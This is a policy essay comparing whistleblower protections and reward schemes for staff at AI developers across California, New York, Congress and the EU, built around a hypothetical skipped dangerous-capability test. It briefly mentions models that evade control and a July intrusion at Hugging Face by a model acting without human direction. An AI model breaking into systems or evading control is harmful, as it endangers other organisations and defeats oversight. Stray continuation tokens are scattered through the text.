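Some of the aviation safeguards are recent or were weak in practice. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to inspect the delegated work and act on what it finds. The 2020 law gave the agency direct approval of individual delegates and required an expert panel to review the arrangement. The panel criticized Boeing's safety culture, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

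Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, thinks six to eight of his experienced colleagues would have spotted the flaw in MCAS if Boeing had briefed them on the design. He said this after the crashes, when the flaw was obvious, but his point is plausible. Direct government review could have caught the problem without any Boeing employee risking their career. California's officials do not review the design of a dangerous-capability assessment before a model's release, so they depend more on company insiders to report a deficient one.

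When an aircraft needs a Boeing delegate's approval, the delegate's refusal can also stop the delivery and leave a record for the FAA to find. Tarnwick's evaluator can refuse to endorse a test, but the release committee can still ship the model unless the company's own framework requires her approval.

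## American law for AI company insiders

If Tarnwick's release committee overrules its evaluator, she may consider telling someone outside the company. A few years ago, an AI developer's contracts could have made doing so cost her a lot of money. California has since passed whistleblower clauses written for AI companies, and New York has urged AI workers to use its anonymous portal. Congress is considering a federal law, but none of these measures includes a reward.

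### What kept AI staff quiet

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the agreement at a Senate hearing that September. According to San Francisco Public Press, he said departing staff would lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company or tell anybody they had signed. An evaluator who signed such an agreement could not say publicly that a test had been poor, even if she revealed no trade secrets.

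In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

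A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, which would conflict with the SEC's Rule 21F-17. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

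By then OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause from future contracts and released former staff from it, except where the clause was mutual. Anthropic also removed such clauses and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. Both companies can still enforce ordinary confidentiality rules, and OpenAI cited its own when it parted ways with three researchers in October 2026.

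### Who has protection in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected any employee who reported a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a supervisor. In April 2025, while California was preparing its AI policy, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that repeating this protection for AI staff would achieve little. They recommended also protecting people who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

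The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates new duties for developers, and any employee can report a breach of them under existing whistleblower law. It also lets a smaller group, called covered employees, report certain dangers even if the developer has done nothing illegal.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes injury or property loss. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read the definition of a covered employee broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only the team handling catastrophic risks.

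Tarnwick's biology and cyberattack evaluators would almost certainly qualify. The engineer who manages its checkpoints might not, but the older law would still protect her if she reported that the system card described the wrong version of the model.

Neither law protects contractors, unless a court decides that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract is really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious gap because frontier developers often use contractors to evaluate models and look for weaknesses. A contractor whose access Tarnwick had ended after six days could report this to the state, but California's employment law would not stop Tarnwick from cancelling her contract.

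### What staff can report, and to whom

A covered employee who reports a danger rather than a breach needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. Throughout SB 53, a catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

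This leaves out some very serious dangers. A model that could help criminals shut down hospitals would not qualify if people directed each attack, however many patients died. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents would not qualify either. The July intrusion at Hugging Face involved a model acting without human direction, but an employee who foresaw it would have needed reason to expect enormous damage. Without that, she could still have relied on a breach of SB 53 if she had evidence of one.

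The threshold is especially hard to meet for an evaluator reporting a skipped test, because she lacks the results that might have shown whether the model is dangerous. She will usually have to report a breach instead, such as a false statement in the system card or a failure to follow the safety framework.

How much she can report therefore depends partly on what Tarnwick promised. Bullock and Arnold warned that protecting only reports about breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 has no such general restriction, but staff still have fewer breaches to report if their developer's framework is vague.

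If Tarnwick's framework is ambiguous and the evaluator reasonably reads it as requiring a test, the law should protect her even if a court later prefers the company's reading. This matters because OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over how to read a framework like this in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Covered employees can report concerns to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The older law lets any employee report a breach to a wider range of government agencies. Neither law lists journalists, campaign groups or outside researchers. The insiders who told The Washington Post about GPT-4o's hurried tests could not have relied on these clauses. Kokotajlo would still have had no clear protection for a public warning.

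The Attorney General runs a general whistleblower hotline that staff can use. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, and the Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The Attorney General can share the reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

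The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law. A covered employee might therefore lawfully warn the state about a dangerous model and find that nobody there has the power to act.

### Reporting inside the company

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. The company has to update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

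If Tarnwick's chief executive had ordered the false cyberattack score, the company would still have to tell the other directors about the complaint. SB 53 would let it keep the complaint from the chief executive but wouldn't require it to. The directors might not hear for three months, and Tarnwick could release the model before then. The evaluator can go to the Attorney General at any point, because California doesn't require her to complain internally first.

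SB 53 lets an employee use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the law may not protect someone who sincerely reports a mistaken suspicion and then loses her anonymity.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending one every year and having staff acknowledge it. This should also help clarify which employees the company considers covered.

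### If the company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue under much the same test that applied in Trevor Murray's case against UBS. If she shows that her report contributed to the developer's action against her, the developer has to justify that action.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends, for example to restore her job. The judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would discourage her colleagues from reporting, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. An early order might be worth more to an employee than even a large judgment after a wait as long as Murray's.

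A developer that loses an employee's lawsuit may have to pay the employee's legal fees. The California Labor Commissioner can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. The Institute for Law & AI considers this far too small to deter a large developer and expects employees' lawsuits to be a better deterrent.

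Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for not providing compensatory or punitive damages or setting a clear time limit for lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI says whistleblowers who sue can get damages. SB 53 preserves the remedies in other state laws, which supports the institute's view, but the first employee to sue may have to argue the point in court.

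A recent dismissal shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has retaliated. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denied discriminating against anyone. SB 53 makes a developer prove its explanation in such a case, but only if the law protects the employee's concern. Concerns about child safety would seldom meet its catastrophic-risk threshold.

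### The last-minute changes to SB 53

Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, corporate officers and board members as well as employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted the new protections to covered employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors and the loss of independent audits among several concessions to the bill's opponents. It added that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

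Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which helps tech whistleblowers, told San Francisco Public Press that the narrower coverage threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, said insiders would need "a crystal ball" to show a danger was big enough to report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, defended the compromise. Gandhi said that if the bill protected too many people, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' fears about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

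SB 53 protects reports to people inside the company and to officials, who must consider trade secrets before they share anything. It doesn't protect people who speak to the press, which weakens the argument about trade secrets. A contractor's report to the Attorney General also seems no more likely to leak than an employee's. Gandhi's worry about unfair claims is more plausible, since each additional person protected could file one, but nobody has evidence yet of how often that would happen.

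Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 that has hurt nobody, including a false test score. San Francisco Public Press went too far in its criticism when it wrote that staff have protection only if the problem they report has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Most of the requirements for actual harm are in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who is a covered employee and what companies must report to the state. That definition doesn't limit employees to reporting incidents that have already happened.

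*More on SB 53* argues against the whistleblower clauses, saying that California already protected whistleblowers well and that the additions have serious side effects. It attributes the popularity of such clauses in AI laws to the leading companies' belief that their own work could be catastrophic.

### No public cases so far

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and there appears to be no publicly known tip or retaliation case under its whistleblower clauses. The state keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can infer little from this about how many people have come forward.

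From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the legislature and the governor on what covered employees have told the office. These reports could provide the first official evidence of whether AI staff use the law. But the Attorney General has to combine the information and remove anything that would identify people or reveal trade secrets. If only three people reported problems in 2026, the office might be able to publish little more than that number.

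The required report also covers only tips that the office has reviewed and that came from covered employees under the new clauses. It may therefore leave out the engineer who reports the wrong checkpoint under the older law, contractors, and everyone who used a company's internal channel. A low count could mean that there were few problems, few people dared to report them, or most reports went elsewhere.

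### New York's anonymous portal

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has already asked AI workers for information, although the state's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. On 17 September 2026, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reported that James had published an alert directing them to her office's secure whistleblower portal, which people can use anonymously. The alert named no company or investigation.

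James's alert came about eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Besides the RAISE Act, it cites New York's data-security law, the SHIELD Act, and the office's power to act on fraud, hacking and breaches of privacy, including violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. These other laws apply more clearly to an AI agent that breaks into another company than to a company that skips a safety test. Until January, an insider reporting deficient testing in New York would probably have to show that the company had also deceived someone.

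In November, *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will work on data privacy, scams, cybersecurity and online safety and advise the rest of the office on AI. James did not mention dangerous-capability assessments, but a specialist unit gives New York a better chance of understanding a technical tip. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

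As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a separate section on employee protections. New York will instead rely on its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It protects people who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they don't predict 50 casualties.

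But unlike California's law, section 740 normally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer, and to give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. They can skip this step in some situations, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger or when they reasonably believe their supervisor already knows and won't act. An evaluator whose own manager had dropped three successful attacks from the count could probably use the second exception. Someone who had noticed an accidental mix-up of checkpoints would be safer telling a manager first.

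Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. If Tarnwick fires an evaluator after an anonymous tip, the company can say it didn't know who sent it.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI company insiders. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two organisations later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

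The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry, regardless of the size of their company's models. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company.

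A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the same procedure that aviation workers use. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, the whistleblower could move the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, which an aviation worker can't do. Successful claimants would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into private arbitration.

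Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the federal proposals. They argue that its standard is familiar, because a similar one has protected federal employees for decades and courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill's standard is much easier to meet than California's.

The bill offers weaker protection for reports of deficient testing, though, because federal law does not generally require dangerous-capability assessments and SB 53 is a state law. An evaluator who reported a skipped test would have to argue that the company was failing to respond to a specific danger, again without the test result that might show one. She would have a much stronger claim if Tarnwick had lied about the test to its investors or a federal agency, because the lie could violate federal securities law or the False Claims Act.

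In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December and does not appear to have enacted the amendment. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues find it weaker than Grassley's bill, although it too would protect people who reasonably believe their reports, whether internal or external, and would bar companies from requiring arbitration in advance.

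| | California, SB 53 | California, Labor Code 1102.5 | New York, Labor Law 740 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Any breach of the law | Any breach of the law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses |
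| Main remedies | Early court orders, legal fees, other remedies under state law | Damages, court orders, penalty of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages for wilful retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal costs |
| Contracts | Developers can't use contracts to prevent protected reports | Employers can't have policies that prevent protected reports | No specific clause | Contracts can't waive rights or require arbitration |
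| Reward | None | None | None | None |

All four help the evaluator only if the company punishes her. At best, after possibly years of litigation, she ends up roughly where she would have been if she had kept quiet.

Kokotajlo's case shows why the treatment of contracts matters. Under SB 53, OpenAI could not use an exit agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. It could still try to stop a former employee from criticising the company in public, and SB 53 has no clause about taking back equity. A court might well treat the threat of losing $2 million as a way of preventing a report, but the statute does not settle the question. It also does not mention former employees, whom the federal bill expressly covers.

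### Companies' own reporting policies

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel but does not require them to publish their policies for it. As of July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies to have published its whistleblowing policy. It did so in 2024, the year of the dispute over its exit agreements.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy describes how employees can report problems and prohibits retaliation. Transformer found it very general, with few specific guarantees for those who use it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Most employees' contracts let the company dismiss them at any time, and those dismissed could lose valuable future equity.

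Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, without a scandal or regulator forcing it to. Meta and Alphabet didn't respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. AIWI had been campaigning for companies to publish their policies, and its founder, Karl Koch, said an AI company he declined to name had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

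Publishing a policy is easy for a company and lets staff compare their protections before they need them. Describing how to file a complaint reveals no trade secrets, although executives reasonably fear that some employees will leak them and call it whistleblowing. A clear internal route might reduce leaks. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the press.

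The little evidence about whether AI staff trust these channels isn't encouraging. Campaigners who interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers in 2025 heard that many didn't know about, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using it, rather than dismissal. The interviews weren't a representative survey, and people who talk to whistleblowing campaigners may be more suspicious than their colleagues.

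If that second employee is right, the retaliation laws will help less than they seem to, because it is hard to prove why a company fired someone and much harder to prove why it left her out of a meeting or gave an interesting project to someone else.

Koch wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive and what they did about them. By December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to this. Without such figures, an evaluator at a developer like Tarnwick cannot tell from the policy whether the last person who reported a concern under it got a test repeated.

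## The European Union's channel for reports about AI models

An insider who doesn't trust her company's own channel can report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first regulator's channel specifically for AI staff. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge.

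### How the tool works

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to certain AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The contractor whose access Tarnwick ended after six days could therefore use the tool, wherever she lives.

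Tipsters can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can also track a report and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The inbox is especially useful for tips about testing, because officials will probably need someone to explain a log full of checkpoint identifiers.

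The Office accepts reports about possible breaches of the AI Act and other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. Tipsters don't need definite proof. Three staff members receive all the reports and need the tipster's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI.

The Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 whether it is the right authority. It should then tell the tipster within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it is doing about the report. AIWI thinks these commitments look promising but says it can't verify how well the Office keeps them.

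People without a professional connection have fewer options. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes two other routes, both requiring complainants to give their names. The first covers complaints about AI systems but excludes breaches of the articles on general-purpose models, which contain the duty to test. The second is only for companies that build products on another developer's model, and the developer they accuse can get access to the file. A watchdog group like the Midas Project, which based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on published documents, fits neither route, although it could still write to the Office informally.

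The Office should be able to understand a technical tip. It has more than 140 staff, and most of the 40 or more people in its AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### When legal protection began

For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but little legal protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) to people who report breaches of the Act, but it took effect only on 2 August 2026. Until then, tipsters were protected only if the breach also fell within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy. AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so AI staff should have been protected all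 along, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

The EU amended the AI Act a few weeks before that date. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the protection for whistleblowers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes to the Act, shows that Article 87 and the general starting date of 2 August 2026 stayed the same. The AI Office's enforcement powers are also still on their original schedule, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

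A developer that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. A skipped test on one of these models may therefore not be a breach yet.

National law could also leave gaps. A directive sets out what EU countries' laws must achieve, but it generally can't impose duties on a private employer by itself, so employees normally have to rely on the national law that implements it. If a country's whistleblower law lists the EU legislation it covers and its parliament hasn't added the AI Act, an employee there might have to argue in court that she is protected.

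### What the directive protects

Suppose Tarnwick has an office in Dublin, and an evaluator there discovers that the company skipped the cyberattack test. She qualifies for protection if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. The directive also protects contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. California's SB 53 protects only a narrow group of employees.

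The directive's definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, even if they are not unlawful. This could help an evaluator who reports weak elicitation. For example, if Tarnwick ran a biology test on a model that refused to answer, it might argue that it had technically evaluated the model. The evaluator could reply that the test defeated the purpose of the evaluation requirement.

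A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. EU countries must encourage people to report internally first where this would be effective and safe, but they can't make it a condition of protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects people who report to an EU body such as the AI Office on the same terms as people who report to a national authority.

The conditions for going public are stricter. The evaluator has protection if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public sooner if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

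- the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public;
- reporting to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation;
- an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence.

If Tarnwick plans to release the model next week, a three-month wait would end long after the release. The evaluator may find it hard to show an imminent danger without the missing test's result. If Tarnwick is about to delete the relevant checkpoint, the risk of losing evidence would be a better argument. The insiders who told The Washington Post about GPT-4o's hurried tests would have had to meet one of these conditions to be protected, unless a national press freedom law covered them.

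If Tarnwick punishes the evaluator, she has to show that she made a report and suffered harm at work. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless Tarnwick proves that it had good reasons for its actions. SB 53 and the American laws that Trevor Murray and aviation workers relied on also require the employee to show first that the report contributed to the punishment.

The directive forbids retaliation such as withheld promotions and training, changes of duties, poor appraisals and ostracism. These resemble the subtle consequences that one AI employee told campaigners to expect. The evaluator is still protected if she reported anonymously and Tarnwick later identified her. But Tarnwick could try to rebut the presumption by proving that it did not know about her report when it changed her duties.

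An employee can't sign these rights away, and she isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed she had to reveal the information to expose a breach. She can be penalized for knowingly making a false report.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, lists several signs that a company has a healthy attitude to risk. They include internal reporting channels that staff use, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against anyone who gives an authority information about systemic risks. These are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company that signed the Code could argue that it need not do all of them. The EU's whistleblower directive is stricter because it requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel and answer reports within about three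 months.

### A tip from California

Now suppose the evaluator works at Tarnwick's headquarters in San Francisco. She sends the AI Office the name of the model, the date on which the release committee approved it and a copy of the test log, which has no entries under cyberattacks. Tarnwick sells the model in Europe, so the AI Act applies even though the company is American.

Article 55 requires Tarnwick to evaluate the model whether or not its framework promises a particular test. Tarnwick could argue that its biology tests met this duty, since the article lists no specific tests. The Office would then have to decide whether an evaluation without a cyberattack test was adequate.

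Under Article 91, the Office can ask for Tarnwick's evaluation records and any other information it needs to judge whether the company complied. The Office must specify what it wants and set a deadline. Tarnwick risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If Tarnwick signed the Code, it should already have a detailed description of its evaluations and their results ready for the Office.

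If the documents are inconclusive, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can also ask Tarnwick to fix the breach, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The 2026 amendments let the Office inspect business premises, but that power applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The articles on models contain no similar power.

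A tip would help the Office judge the answer it gets. Curtis Ewbank said that Boeing's managers withheld possible cases when European regulators asked about them. If Tarnwick described a cyberattack test that never took place, an official who had already seen the log would know the description was false.

A precise question could also reveal that somebody had talked. If only five people knew about the empty entry, Tarnwick's managers might work out who sent the tip. The Office could reduce this risk by including the log in a broader request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. A developer can therefore no longer assume that a tip prompted a request.

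An evaluator in California has much weaker legal protection for reporting to the EU than a colleague in Dublin. AIWI notes that the European ban on retaliation applies to people whose employment contracts come under EU law, so the Californian can use the EU's reporting tool but isn't protected by the ban. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to foreign regulators.

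Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code has a broader list of recipients, but it protects only reports about breaches of federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not be enough. The evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that Tarnwick had also broken an American law, for example by not running a test that its framework promised and SB 53 therefore required. She might then have to persuade a court that the EU's AI Office counts as a government agency.

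Tarnwick could also sue her for sending the test log to Brussels. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't mention foreign officials, so Tarnwick could argue that the immunity doesn't apply.

She would be safer if she also reported the skipped test to California's Attorney General. If Tarnwick misled its investors about testing, she could also go to the SEC. AIWI says that reporting to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit the SEC's protection. She should talk to a lawyer before sending anything. One insider in AIWI's survey wanted a channel where sharing information was certain to be "both authorized and appropriate", and an American who writes to the AI Office doesn't have that certainty.

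### No published figures on use

The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports. The directive asks EU countries for yearly statistics, if available, on reports to their national authorities, but this doesn't cover reports to the AI Office. California's Attorney General, by contrast, must start publishing yearly reports in 2027.

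The Office has not publicly credited a tip with starting any inquiry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had disclosed incidents by then, so the Commission would not have needed an insider's tip to start asking questions.

### Why the Office pays no rewards

The AI Office does not pay for tips. The directive requires EU countries to give whistleblowers free advice and allows those countries to offer financial help during legal proceedings, but it does not entitle whistleblowers to a share of any fine.

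Some Europeans object to rewards on moral grounds. They see reporting as a civic duty or a form of free speech, and paid informants can remind people of the secret police in East Germany and elsewhere. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that people who disclose information for personal gain do not deserve particularly strong protection. The Whistleblower Directive is less strict about motives, since its conditions concern whether people reasonably believe their information, not why they report it.

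In 2014, when Britain was still in the EU, its financial regulators argued against rewards on practical grounds. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament they had found no evidence that the American programmes produced more or better reports. They thought rewards would help only a few whistleblowers, cost a lot to administer, and encourage malicious reports and entrapment. They also worried that employees would bypass their companies' internal channels, and that courts would distrust witnesses who stood to gain.

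In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Theo Nyreröd and the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo compared such objections with research on the American programmes and found many of the objections poorly supported. Defenders of rewards also point out that a false tip normally earns nothing, because the government pays only after it wins a case, and that penalties on the companies cover the cost of the rewards.

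The defenders of rewards have the better evidence on quality and internal reporting. The British regulators were writing only two years after the SEC's first award, so they didn't have Dey and colleagues' evidence that larger rewards don't lower the quality of suits, or the later SEC figures on internal complaints. But the regulators were right that rewards benefit few people, while retaliation can affect anyone who reports.

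Europe allows rewards for tips in some areas. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 lets member countries pay for tips about insider dealing and market manipulation, and Hungary's competition authority pays for evidence of cartels. The AI Act's fines would be large enough to fund similar payments. If the AI Office imposed a fine of €15 million and used the SEC's range of 10% to 30%, the tipster would receive between €1.5 million and €4.5 million. The same percentages of California's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000.

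European insiders can already seek rewards in the United States. In 2021 about a fifth of SEC awards went to people outside the country, according to AIWI. Tarnwick's evaluator in Dublin might therefore prefer to take her evidence to the SEC, but she could earn an award only if Tarnwick had broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about the test.

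## Which rewards and protections produce credible tips

Legislators who want more tips about deficient testing have to decide how much money, protection and secrecy to offer whistleblowers. Existing programmes combine these in very different ways.

| Programme | Reward | Protection | Anonymity | Who screens tips | What the tipster must show | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 10–30% of money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Reinstatement and double back pay, for people who report to the SEC | Yes, through a lawyer | SEC staff, often after a lawyer | Original information that leads to a successful case | Accounting fraud fell at companies newly exposed to rewards |
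| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | Reinstatement and double back pay | Only while the suit is under seal | A lawyer, then the Justice Department | A knowing falsehood that mattered to a federal payment | Larger rewards brought more suits, and the government joined a larger share |
| Vehicle defects (NHTSA) | 10–30% of money collected, at the agency's discretion | Ban on retaliation | Confidentiality for serious dangers | NHTSA staff | A serious safety problem that is new to the agency | One award |
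| NASA incident reports | No money, but a waiver of punishment for inadvertent violations | The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone | NASA deletes the names | NASA analysts | A mistake or hazard, without proof | Usually over 10,000 reports a month; effect on accidents unknown |
| Aviation complaints | None | Reinstatement, lost pay, compensation | Not for a retaliation claim | FAA and OSHA staff | A suspected safety violation | The FAA found violations in about 8.5% of complaints |
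| California, SB 53 | None | Lawsuits and early court orders | Anonymous channel inside the company | The company or the Attorney General's staff | Reasonable cause to suspect a breach or a catastrophic danger | None published |
| EU AI Office | None | Ban on retaliation, for people with EU employment contracts | Yes, with a secure inbox | Three AI Office staff | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | None published |

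### What the differences can show

The programmes' results are a poor basis for ranking them because they also depend on conditions in each field. Qui tam suits recover billions of dollars partly because the government spends heavily on health care. NASA receives thousands of reports a month because small mistakes are common in aviation and reporting one is easy. NHTSA has made only one award, but few of its cases end in a large enough penalty, so it would have few awards to make even under the SEC's rules.

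Changes within a single programme are better evidence. The False Claims Act study by Dey and colleagues suggests that larger rewards bring more people forward without lowering the quality of their cases. Berger and Lee's finding that accounting fraud fell after Dodd-Frank also supports rewards. But Dodd-Frank introduced both rewards and new protection from retaliation, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

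Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for anonymity, the number of staff who read tips, or how much evidence a tipster must provide. The data on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections cover too few cases to support a conclusion. Legislators have to rely on case studies, theory and laboratory experiments for everything except financial rewards.

Rewards don't guarantee good cases. In an earlier version of their False Claims Act study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of the suits ended in settlements and that only half of the whistleblowers had complained internally first. They acknowledged that these figures raise the concern that the Act attracts meritless suits. But whistleblowers were less likely to complain internally at badly governed firms, which were also less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to retaliate. Some of those who skipped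 the internal channel may have done so because they expected their employer to ignore or punish them.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

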